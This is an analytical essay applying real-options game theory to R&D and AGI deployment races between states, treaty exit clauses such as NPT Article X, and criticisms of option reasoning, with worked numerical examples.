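*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000; final version 2002) found that rivals may delay together. In the model, two firms can each pay a fixed sum to start a research project. Once started, a project has a constant chance of success each year, and the first success wins a patent whose value changes randomly over time. When one firm starts, the other has less reason to wait, because its rival could now win the patent at any time. It therefore starts sooner than it otherwise would, and from then on both have the same chance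 of winning. A firm that foresees this may delay its own start.

Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until near the finish because the others will follow anyone who breaks away early. Firms that delay together can wait longer than a single firm would.

Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, gives a numerical example in which starting a project costs 100, the patent's value grows by 2% a year with 25% volatility, the interest rate is 5%, and a project succeeds at a rate of 10% a year. With those figures, the formulas in the earlier paper imply that a firm without rivals should start when the patent is worth 414. In a race, the leader starts at 161 and the follower at 397. Starting at once would break even at a patent value of 130. The table shows what the opportunities are worth at that value.

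| Case | Value if one firm holds both projects | Combined value if two rivals hold them | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 12 | One preempts |
| Success rate of 20% a year | 40 | 5 | One preempts |
| Success rate of 50% a year | 40 | 1 | One preempts |
| Volatility of 35% | 51 | 47 | Both delay |

In the first case, two rivals who both gave up their projects would lose 12 between them, or about 6 each. A government that valued its right to build as though nobody else had one would ask for far too much. However, the last row shows that rivalry does not always make the loss from renunciation small. Raising volatility from 25% to 35% adds about a quarter to the value for a single holder, but it almost quadruples the value for the two rivals because it changes what they do.

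Joint delay is also fragile. Even where it is a stable outcome, so is an early race in which each firm starts only because it fears the other is about to. Weeds expects firms to settle on delay because it leaves both better off. That may be reasonable for two pharmaceutical companies, but it is less convincing for two governments with a history of mistrust.

According to Weeds, a lasting first-mover advantage favours preemption, while long projects and a good chance of catching up favour delay. Frontier AI could fit either description. The lead is temporary if laggards can copy a leader's methods within months, but it may last if a leading model speeds up its owner's later research.

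Moving second is sometimes an advantage. *Strategic Investment in Technological Innovations* (Huisman and Kort, 1998) studied how preemption and second-mover advantages affect the timing of technology investment. In the model in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), the first firm to invest gets a larger market share, but the second learns from the first's experience. The result is either preemption or a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to invest first. Dai and co-authors find that a war of attrition also destroys much of the option's value, because firms enter too late. A state that hopes to learn from another's frontier programme could likewise wait too long.

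### Tan's race to deploy

In all these models, a firm that loses the race loses its investment or its opportunity. Tan, whose paper dates from December 2025 and was last revised in May 2026, adds a disaster that strikes both sides. Two states are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and *D* the loss that each state suffers if it is not. The follower receives a share *S* of the prize. The state that deploys first, the leader, can expect

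(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines, because a state that holds back is no safer from its rival's system than the rival is. Tan assumes that a state will deploy when leading is worth more than following. Subtracting one line from the other removes the catastrophe term, leaving a preemption threshold of

*V* = *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)π].

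The second threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold, is the prize at which the leader's own expected payoff becomes positive:

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)π].

In an illustrative case, the chance of success is 0.8, deployment costs 1, each state loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. Leading is worth 0.8*V* − 3 and following is worth −2. Preempting is better than following once the prize, *V*, is above 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, but deployment has a positive value only when *V* is above 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where each state would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other do so.

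If each state would lose 20 in a catastrophe instead of 10, the second threshold rises to 6.25 and the first stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range between them without deterring either state. Even the survival threshold is too low for the two states together, because the leader ignores the follower's loss. When both losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only above 6.25 if each state would lose 10, and only above 11.25 if each would lose 20.

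Spending longer on safety research shrinks the dangerous region, but it also means states would race for a slightly smaller prize. Tan assumes that π, the chance of success, is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.4 a year, four years of research gives a π of about 0.8, and a little under six years gives 0.9. Raising π from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the survival threshold from 3.75 to 2.22 and the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 1.11.

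### Why the catastrophe does not always cancel

The model belongs to the real options tradition and describes the prize's movements in the form used for risk-neutral pricing, but neither threshold includes volatility. Tan acknowledges this and does not price the option to wait, leaving that to later research. Because the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, they cannot measure how much a state loses by giving up the chance to decide later.

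They also leave out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose the prize is 2, which lies inside the suicide region. Leading is worth −1.4 and following −2, so a state that is sure its rival will deploy should go first. But if both wait, each gets 0, so the race happens only if each expects the other to deploy.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows the same assumption. In the nuclear case, a state that does not strike first survives and gets a payoff of about 0. The threshold for a first strike is then [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] ÷ π, the same as the survival threshold for AGI when the winner takes everything. The two cases differ because the model assumes a nuclear rival will hold back and an AGI rival will not.

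Suppose a state can deploy first today, or wait and accept a probability *q* that its rival will deploy. Leading is worth −1.4 and waiting is worth −2*q*, so the state should deploy only if *q* is above 70%. With a catastrophe cost of 20, leading is worth −3.4 and following −4, and the required probability rises to 85%. With a cost of 100, it is 97%. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a state that has any real doubt about its rival's intentions. This helps explain why *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the contrasting conclusion that a high enough cost makes a moratorium self-interested.

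Accounting for the value of waiting raises the threshold for preemption further. Suppose the prize is worth 2 on average, but next year will turn out to be worth either 8, with a probability of ¼, or nothing. A state with no rival would wait and deploy only if the prize were 8, which makes the right to wait worth ¼ × (0.8 × 8 − 3) = 0.85. If a rival will deploy either today or never, the state should preempt only if the probability that the rival deploys today is above 79%, instead of 70%.

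Tan argues that the race has already begun, so each side can assume the other is accelerating. Tan's evidence is that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. This is weak support for the model, because governments would behave the same way if they thought the prize was well above the survival threshold or did not believe the warnings. Speeding up research is also a smaller step than deploying a system that its owner expects to do more harm than good.

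The cancellation also fails if the states are not equally careful. In the example with a prize of 2, suppose a state gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.6. Following is then worth −4 instead of −2, and the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the severity of the catastrophe. If the figures are reversed, so that the state thinks its rival is more careful, it should preempt only for a prize above 5. A limited disaster that frightened both governments could therefore speed up the race or slow it down, depending on whom each trusted more to build safely.

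### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the leader liable for an unsafe deployment, through a catastrophe bond or a deposit held by an independent custodian. Only the leader pays, so the liability does not cancel out when a state compares leading with following. In the example, a catastrophe costs each state 10. A liability of 20 raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two states together.

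Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends smaller ones, aimed mainly at disasters that people would survive. Smaller deposits could have more effect than this recommendation implies. In the formula, the leader pays the liability only if the system proves unsafe, but Tan describes a deposit that the leader forfeits for any deployment without a safety certificate. A leader who deployed without one would be certain to lose the deposit, so in the example a deposit of 4 would have the same effect as a liability of 20.

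The other proposal is to guarantee the follower part of the prize, as a "windfall clause" would. A 40% share also raises the preemption threshold to 6.25, and an equal split removes the motive to preempt. If the prize is only 2, a share of about 19% is enough to prevent preemption.

A promise of future payment is probably worth little, because the winner in this model dominates every other state and the loser would have no means of collecting its share. Equity in the leading developer or access to its computing power, handed over before the race is decided, would be harder to take back, though a dominant state could still do so.

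According to Tan, monitoring helps at first, since a state that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful. It may do harm when the rival is about to succeed, because a laggard that sees this could rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants monitoring combined with a shared prize.

### When rivals can see each other stop

The model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) gives more reason for optimism about monitoring. Two firms advance a technology gradually, and each can stop at any time. Progress at the frontier risks ending both firms' profits, but once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built. The paper notes that the players could also be countries.

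If firms can observe each other's progress immediately and reliably, there is a limit to how far the race can go. A firm gains from a little more progress only if the percentage rise in its profit, with its rival standing still, exceeds the added risk of disaster. The limit is the point at which it no longer does. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop, will have nothing to gain by going on alone, and will stop too.

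In one of the paper's examples, the gain from progress when the firms are level is 0.8 per unit of time. The risk starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.4. The ceiling is at

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 3.5 units of time.

The race also continues at least as far as 1.9, where a monopolist would stop. Rivals therefore develop the technology further than one careful owner would, but only up to a ceiling, which falls to 1.7 if the starting risk doubles to 0.4. Greater danger ends the race sooner in this model, whereas it has no effect on the race in Tan's.

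The two results differ because they make different assumptions about whether a state can still respond after observing its rival. In Tan's model, the first thing a laggard sees may be a deployment that has already decided the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, each state can see the other stop and respond before a disaster occurs. Which model fits frontier AI better depends largely on whether danger builds up over many visible training runs or arrives with a single system.

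Fudenberg and Koh also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Their statements are consistent with a coordination problem, but chief executives risk little by making them, and neither man speaks for a government.

### Slow detection and distrust

The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops is then at a disadvantage until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In another of the paper's examples, interest is 10% a year and a continuing race brings disaster at an average rate of once a year. For each unit of current yearly profit, a firm's position is worth 10 if both firms stop together, 1.18 if both race for ever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

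If detection takes more than 15 years on average, racing for ever becomes a stable outcome, and racing for ever makes disaster certain. Firms might still stop together, but nothing guarantees it. The 15-year limit is long because the race in this example is so dangerous. If the disaster rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the limit would be seven years.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each side fears that the other would not stop under any circumstances. With an average detection delay of two years, the example gives these results.

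| Belief that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both always race until disaster |
| Between about 9% and 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | A race to disaster between two willing sides becomes unlikely as trust grows |

At a belief of 50%, the chance that two willing sides race forever is at most 4.4%. These thresholds are low because, in the example, stopping together is much better than racing. If the prize were larger or the danger smaller, governments would need more trust.

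Faster detection does not always help rivals stop. At a belief of about 8%, the two sides can still stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each side loses little by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped, and when both do this, neither stops. Below seven months, each side would learn of the other's decision soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore make a treaty between very distrustful states less stable, and negotiators cannot assume that some monitoring is better than none.

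The ceiling depends on two further assumptions that a treaty might not satisfy. The first is that stopping is permanent. If a firm can resume, the threat of resuming may push the race past the ceiling or lead both sides to stop earlier. The second is that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous, continuing adds only the increase in risk, so even a severe risk will not end the race once it has stopped growing. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms in that position as having "nothing left to lose".

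### What the right is worth against different rivals

A state's loss from renouncing is its expected payoff with the right to build minus its expected payoff without it. Both payoffs depend on the rival. The table below illustrates this with the earlier numbers: a success chance of 0.8, a deployment cost of 1, a catastrophe cost of 10, and a prize that has an expected value of 2 today and will turn out next year to be worth either 8 or nothing. It assumes that the rival deploys now or never and that the state can deploy first.

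| What the rival does | Value to the state if it keeps the right | Value if it renounces | Loss from renouncing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has renounced, whatever the state does | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Will deploy unless the state does so first | −1.4 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Cannot be observed; 40% chance that it deploys | −0.29 | −0.8 | 0.51 |
| Cannot be observed; 80% chance that it deploys | −1.4 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
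| Will renounce if the state does, and deploy otherwise | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 (a gain) |

The right is worth most when the rival has already gone, because the state can then wait safely. If the rival would renounce in return, as in the last row, the right has negative value, because keeping it leads the rival to deploy. Otherwise, the right is worth least when the rival will probably deploy but might not, because waiting is dangerous and rushing to deploy may start a disaster that would otherwise not have happened. In the second row, a state too far behind to deploy first would lose nothing by renouncing, since it gets −2 either way.

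Doubling the cost of catastrophe to 20 reduces the loss in the first row from 0.85 to 0.35, because deployment becomes less attractive even without a rival. The loss in the second row stays at 0.6, as Tan's cancellation implies. In the last row, the gain from renouncing rises from 1.4 to 3.4.

The order in which states commit therefore affects how much compensation they can reasonably demand. If one state renounces unconditionally, the first row applies to the other, which can ask for 0.85 to follow. If the treaty takes effect only when both have ratified it, and each believes the alternative is a race, the last row applies to both and neither needs compensation.

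## Withdrawal clauses as a retained option to resume

The losses so far were calculated for a state that can never take its promise back, but many treaties let members leave lawfully. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60% had an exit clause, although fewer than half of the security agreements did. Helfer describes such a clause as an insurance policy. On this view, a state that signs a treaty with an exit clause is closer to suspending its programme than ending it. The state holds a retained option, which is the part of a renounced right that survives because the treaty allows withdrawal and the state still has the means to resume.

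In an illustrative example, a state has stopped its AI programme and signed a treaty. There is a 10% chance that it will one day need the programme badly, in which case the programme would be worth 120. Rebuilding it would cost 40, and leaving the treaty would cost another 20 in sanctions and lost standing. The retained option is worth

0.1 × (120 − 40 − 20) = 6.

Without any treaty, the right to resume would be worth 0.1 × (120 − 40) = 8. By signing, the state therefore loses 2 if it can leave and 8 if it cannot. A government that paid the state 8 to sign a treaty with an exit clause would pay four times the state's loss.

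The penalties and the rebuilding make up the exercise cost of 60. If the penalties rose to 80, the state would gain nothing by leaving, so the option would be worthless.

### What the law allows

The best-known exit clause in arms control is Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and say what the events are. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) notes that most exit clauses ask for no reasons, and that arms control treaties with this wording leave the withdrawing state to judge whether its reasons are good enough.

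Article X also gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A fixed extension might have allowed the treaty to expire one day and release its members without penalty. In the example, release without penalty would raise the value of the option from 6 to 8. In May 1995 the members chose to extend the treaty indefinitely, so a state that wanted to leave could then do so only with a penalty.

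If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains that under this article a member is presumed unable to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the member must give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it needed the consent of every other member, because the Covenant has no exit clause.

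Lawyers still disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a report for the convention's drafters in 1963, thought that states could leave alliances and most trade treaties but that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely. The drafters did not adopt his list. Under his reasoning, a treaty restraining frontier AI would probably be permanent if it had no exit clause, and the state in the example would lose 8.

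A state might also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it signed. This is a weak basis for an option, because the convention defines such changes very narrowly. Helfer's 2005 article cites a review that found no state had ever won a court case with the argument.

### How the option shrinks

A notice period matters most in an emergency. Suppose each month of delay reduces the 120 by 2, because the crisis causes damage before the programme is running. Three months' notice then reduces the retained option's value from 6 to 5.4, and twelve months' notice reduces it to 3.6.

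Some treaties also forbid withdrawal in their first years. The Paris Agreement did so for three years and then required a year's notice. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) describes the result for the United States, which announced its withdrawal in June 2017 but could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The winner brought the country back into the agreement after only 107 days. If the 10% chance in the example were spread evenly over ten years, and a need that arose in the first three could not wait, a three-year bar would reduce the option's value to 0.07 × 60 = 4.2.

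Huikuri and Shim also measured how long 2,536 investment treaties bind a state that wants to leave the day after ratifying. They added up any minimum term, the notice period and any "sunset clause", which protects existing investments after the treaty ends. The totals run from six months to 51 years. About 3% of the treaties allow withdrawal at any time, while 35% allow it only in limited windows, and a state that misses one must wait for the next. Democracies that export capital tend to secure longer commitments from autocratic partners than from democratic ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty may likewise want longer commitments from the states they trust least, but a treaty with the same terms for everyone would bind all states equally.

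The cost of rebuilding also changes while the programme is idle. Engineers leave, and the frontier may advance, as it has been doing quickly in AI. In the table, the rebuilding cost starts at the example's 40 and rises or falls by 20% a year.

| Years since the halt | Option if rebuilding costs 20% more each year | Option if it costs 20% less each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
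| 3 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

The rising cost of resuming fits a state that has stopped while others continue. After five years its exit clause is worth nothing, although the state is still legally free to leave. The falling cost fits a treaty that halts frontier development everywhere while chips continue to improve. Gan's argument that a secret violator could reach a frozen frontier faster each year also applies to a state that leaves openly. An effective treaty may therefore make its exit clause more valuable, and its members may become more nervous about one another over time.

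A state can slow the decay by paying to maintain its skills, as Switzerland did with its ability to build nuclear weapons. If the rebuilding cost is rising by 20% a year, the state should be willing to spend up to 2.9 over three years to keep it at 40. It may not need to spend anything if the treaty leaves related work legal. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects members' right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the same engineers and plants would be useful in a weapons programme. An AI treaty that banned only the largest training runs would similarly allow members to keep most of their researchers and data centres.

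### What leaving costs

States do withdraw from multilateral treaties, though not often. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, found only 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. Schmidt counted a withdrawal only if other states remained bound, whereas Helfer's total probably includes many states that left an old treaty because they had joined its replacement.

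Schmidt also estimated what a departing state loses by comparing how often fellow members and outsiders ratified agreements with it before and after it left a treaty. The comparison used only the 222 cases in which the state was the first to leave, since one departure makes others more likely. In the seven years after an exit, fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state. Outsiders did not react similarly, although they knew of the exit too.

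If new agreements with fellow members would have been worth 100 to the state in the example over those seven years, it would lose about 8 from a 7.9% reduction. Sanctions would have to account for the rest of the assumed penalty of 20. But 7.9% is an average over treaties on every subject, and a frontier AI treaty would be unusual. Schmidt found a larger effect for exits that attracted more public attention, and found that exits from security and economic treaties also harmed cooperation on other subjects. States that expected a severe reaction may also have stayed in their treaties, in which case the data omit the exits that would have brought the largest penalties.

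The difference between members and outsiders suggests that the penalty for leaving depends heavily on who has joined. A state that left an AI treaty would have more to fear if the members included its chip suppliers and main trading partners than if they were mostly countries it rarely dealt with.

A state can also resume in secret and remain a member. Helfer stresses that this differs from exit, which is public and lawful and leaves the state open to scrutiny. If the state expected to lose only 15 from secret work, allowing for the chance of discovery, it would prefer cheating to the exit penalty of 20. A heavier penalty for leaving openly would only strengthen that preference.

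### North Korea and the landmine ban

North Korea used its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargaining tool before exercising it. It gave notice on 12 March 1993. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it cited a US–South Korean military exercise and a demand for special inspections. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme.

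After that deal broke down, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. This gave the other governments one day's warning instead of three months'. Article X does not mention saving up notice, and the members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

North Korea's rebuilding cost was low because the 1994 deal had frozen its reactor and stored its spent fuel without removing either. It restarted the reactor within weeks of withdrawing and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal itself, and its main sanctions began only after the test. A state gives less weight to a penalty it expects to face years later, when it already has what it withdrew to obtain.

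The 2025 withdrawals from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines followed its rules, which require six months' notice and a full explanation. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five of the members that border Russia had decided they might need mines again.

| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
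| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had recommended leaving. Parliamentary approval and the notice period then took nine months for the Baltic states and eleven for Poland. The delay was tolerable because none of them was at war. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six months end, the convention keeps it bound until the conflict is over. Such an exit clause is therefore worth least to a state already at war, which needs it most. Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text does not provide for suspension.

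The five states faced criticism from humanitarian organisations and some fellow members, but no sanctions. They left at about the same time and for the same reason, which probably limited the political damage to each. Rebuilding stockpiles was also cheap. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, but a country with an ordinary arms industry can make more. A frontier AI programme would be much harder to restart, so the landmine case is probably better evidence about the penalties for leaving than about the cost of resuming.

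Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, but the withdrawals show that one threat can lead several members to use their options together. The members of an AI treaty could face the same problem if they all suspected one country of cheating. If five states each had a 10% chance of leaving and decided independently, there would be a 59% chance that all five stayed. If they all responded to the same threat, that chance would rise to 90%, but there would be a 10% chance that all five left at once.

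### What the other members must discount

The other parties have to reduce what they are willing to pay by the value of the option the state retains. In the original example, they should pay nothing. The penalty of 20 is too small to stop the state from resuming, so it would resume in the same 10% of cases with or without the treaty. The treaty would cost the state 2 and make the others no safer.

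An exit clause is more useful to the others if the penalty deters the state from resuming for lesser reasons. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a smaller need, in which the programme would be worth 50. Without a treaty, the state would rebuild for 40 and gain 10. It would not do so if it also had to pay a penalty of 20 to leave a treaty. The right to resume is therefore now worth 10 without a treaty, but still 6 with an exit clause. The table shows what the others gain, depending on how much a resumed programme would harm them.

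| Type of treaty | Loss to the state | Gain to the others if the harm is 100 | Gain to the others if the harm is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Exit with a penalty of 20 | 4 | 20 | 10 |

If the harm is 100, the permanent ban leaves the states better off in total, with a gain of 20 compared with 16 under the exit clause. If the harm is 50, the exit clause does slightly better, with a gain of 6 compared with 5 under the ban. The choice depends on whether a resumed programme would hurt others more than it would help its owner in a crisis. Anyone who thinks a frontier programme could cause a global catastrophe should prefer the ban, provided states would still sign and obey it.

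Helfer's 2005 article supports that proviso. Exit clauses encourage more states to join and let them accept stricter obligations, while a treaty that is too hard to leave may attract fewer members or lead to widespread violations. But when exit is easy, members who fear their partners will leave have less reason to spend money on complying. A government that closed its laboratories because a rival had done the same would want some assurance that the rival's would stay closed.

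*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (Richardson and Stähler, 2018) models this trade-off. Two countries agree on how much weight each will give to the other's welfare when it sets policy, from none to as much as its own. Conditions then change unpredictably, and either country may leave. The possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, which is always less than full but high enough that a country might later want to leave. Greater uncertainty can justify more cooperation if the risk of exit is already high.

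The model assumes that the countries cannot renegotiate before one of them leaves, so it may overstate the likelihood of exit. It still gives a reason to expect that an AI treaty with an exit clause would begin with modest limits. Members could also pay a state in yearly instalments, which would stop if it left. A state paid in full at the start could "take the money and run", a phrase Helfer quotes from an earlier study.

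### Setting a price for leaving

Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, use real options theory to work out what a departing member should pay. They consider a union of two members in which each member's yearly benefit changes at random. A member who leaves pays a one-off cost *k* and a penalty *c*, which goes to the other member. It should leave only when membership is costing it

r(*k* + *c*) + σ/√(2r)

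a year, where r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of its yearly benefit. The first term is the yearly interest on the cost of leaving. The second is the additional loss that the member should put up with in the hope that conditions improve.

In an illustrative case, interest is 4%, volatility is 1, and membership brings a state 2 a year. If leaving costs 60 in total, the state should leave once its losses reach 5.9 a year, and its right to leave is worth 9.4 today. If leaving were free, the state should leave once its losses reach 3.5 a year, and the right would be worth 18.5. With the exit cost at 60, doubling volatility raises the loss at which the state should leave to 9.5 a year and the value of the right to 34.9.

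In this model, notice periods affect the value of membership but not when a member decides to leave. With these figures, a year's notice reduces the value of the right to leave by only 4%, because benefits drift gradually and leaving only stops a loss. The reduction would be much larger for a state that needed to restart an AI programme in an emergency, as in the earlier example with monthly delays.

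The best penalty equals the remaining member's whole loss. The departing member then leaves only if it gains more than the remaining member loses, and the remaining member need not discount the treaty's value for the risk of withdrawal, because it is fully compensated. In the example with two possible needs and a harm of 50, if the state had to pay the others 50 and faced no other sanctions, it would leave only in the greater need. Its option would be worth 0.1 × (120 − 40 − 50) = 3. It would lose 7 by signing and the others would gain 15, for a joint gain of 8, which is more than under either treaty in the table. If the harm and the penalty were both 100, the state would never leave.

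The penalty is hard to collect. Huysmans and Crombez point out that a member will leave unlawfully if the penalty exceeds the cost of doing so. Members of an AI treaty could pay deposits in advance, but a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe is as unrealistic here as in Tan's liability scheme.

They apply their theory to Yugoslavia, whose constitution had no exit clause. Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia and Bosnia-Herzegovina declared independence unilaterally in 1991 and 1992, and fighting followed in three of the four. The later union of Serbia and Montenegro allowed either member to leave after three years. Montenegro waited three years, voted for independence in May 2006 with 55.5% in favour, just above the required 55%, and left peacefully.

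This suggests, but only weakly, that exit clauses prevent conflict. Macedonia also left without a war, and it had no exit clause. Huysmans and Crombez acknowledge that the violence was worst where there were large Serb minorities, and say only that the events are consistent with their theory. A federation is also much harder to leave than a treaty.

### Exit terms for an AI treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets a party leave on about three months' notice without giving reasons. It does not forbid frontier programmes, so a state that left it would have nothing to resume.

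The 2025 draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty in allowing a country to withdraw when its supreme interests are in danger, but it requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

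If the certification worked, a state could leave the agreement but could not restart its programme. Its retained option would be worth nothing, and in the original example it would lose 8 instead of 2 by signing. It should therefore ask for 6 more to sign this draft than to sign a treaty with an ordinary exit clause. The other members would have a reason to pay, because they would no longer have to allow for the 10% chance of the programme restarting.

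## The objection that states do not behave like option holders

The value of 6 for an exit clause was based on the assumption that a government would resume its programme in an emergency and leave it closed otherwise. In earlier examples, the state was similarly assumed to build only after good news, stop when a stage failed, and suffer no harm from holding the right in the meantime. Sceptics doubt that large organisations behave this way, and there are further reasons to doubt that states do.

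### Acting to find out

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, start from the fact that the holder of a share option cannot change what the share is worth, and the market shows that value whatever the holder does. They call this "wait and see". They describe a firm that develops new technology as working by "act and see", because it learns mainly from its own experiments, and those experiments change what it could do next.

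A model can include learning of this kind, as *Pilot Early, Commit Late* does, if the analyst can list the possible results and the choices that follow. But research often produces possibilities that nobody listed. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that such possibilities make exploration more valuable. They imagine an expedition that sails upriver to look for gold and finds it closer to the coast than expected, where a railway is the better way to reach it. An analyst who had priced only the river route would have undervalued the expedition.

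The reply is correct, but unexpected possibilities also make a programme harder to stop. A firm can show that a technology works by selling it, but it cannot show that the technology will never work, because a failed trial proves only that one team did not succeed with the time, money and customers it had. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". A national AI team whose model falls short of the frontier can always answer that it needed more chips, and the programme has no expiry date to end the argument. Managers at one high-technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the firm had formally marked them for closure.

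In the illustrative three-stage programme, the right to start was worth 8 and the freedom to stop was worth 57. If there is more than a 14% chance that the state would pay for all three stages whatever happened, the state should not start, and the right to start is worth nothing.

Adner and Levinthal conclude that option theory suits well-defined investments, such as foreign factories and licences, better than open-ended development. By that standard, a state could treat a reserved data-centre site with a power connection as an option, but a frontier research programme is close to the open-ended development they exclude.

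### A formula at Merck

In *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making*, Bowman and Moskowitz (2001) examine how the drug company Merck used real options to justify investing in a research project. They note that the assumptions in most standard option models can conflict with the conclusions of strategic analysis, so a firm may need to build a new model for each decision. They think this difficulty may partly explain the method's limited use.

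Such a conflict can arise even if the state has a traded twin. In an illustrative case, a programme is worth 100 today and would cost 100, its volatility is 40% a year, and the interest rate is zero. The state decides whether to launch it at the end of a fixed period. The Black–Scholes formula values the right to launch it at 22 if the period is two years and 31 if it is four. A strategist would object that a rival may take the opportunity first. If the chance of that is 30% each year, the two-year right is worth 11 and the four-year right only 7.5.

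Trigeorgis and Reuer accept that formal models often rely on restrictive assumptions that are hard to apply in practice, and they want analysts to combine the models with rules of thumb and knowledge of the organisation. Defenders can also cite McGrath and Nerkar's *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (2004), which studied a large sample of patents and found that research investments by firms in Merck's industry, pharmaceuticals, were consistent with option reasoning.

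That finding concerns why firms invest in new options. Adner and Levinthal propose testing instead whether firms that use option reasoning abandon projects earlier and more often than others. Drug research is also a favourable case, because a clinical trial has a target set in advance and a regulator can reject the drug, whereas a frontier AI programme usually has neither safeguard.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

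Defenders mainly answer that an organisation can commit itself to stopping. Trigeorgis and Reuer recommend a plan that states the conditions for using each option, with milestones, teams to watch for the agreed signals, and rewards for managers who act on them. McGrath and colleagues list other helpful practices, such as publishing a spending limit and having projects evaluated by people who did not start them. They cite a field study of how managers at Denver International Airport pulled back from a troubled baggage-handling system. The city owns the airport, so public bodies can sometimes pull back too.

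McGrath and colleagues oppose rigid rules because an organisation writes them when it knows least. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, respond that their critics mistake a strategic trade-off for an implementation problem. Relaxing a strict rule saves useful discoveries but also lets failed projects continue.

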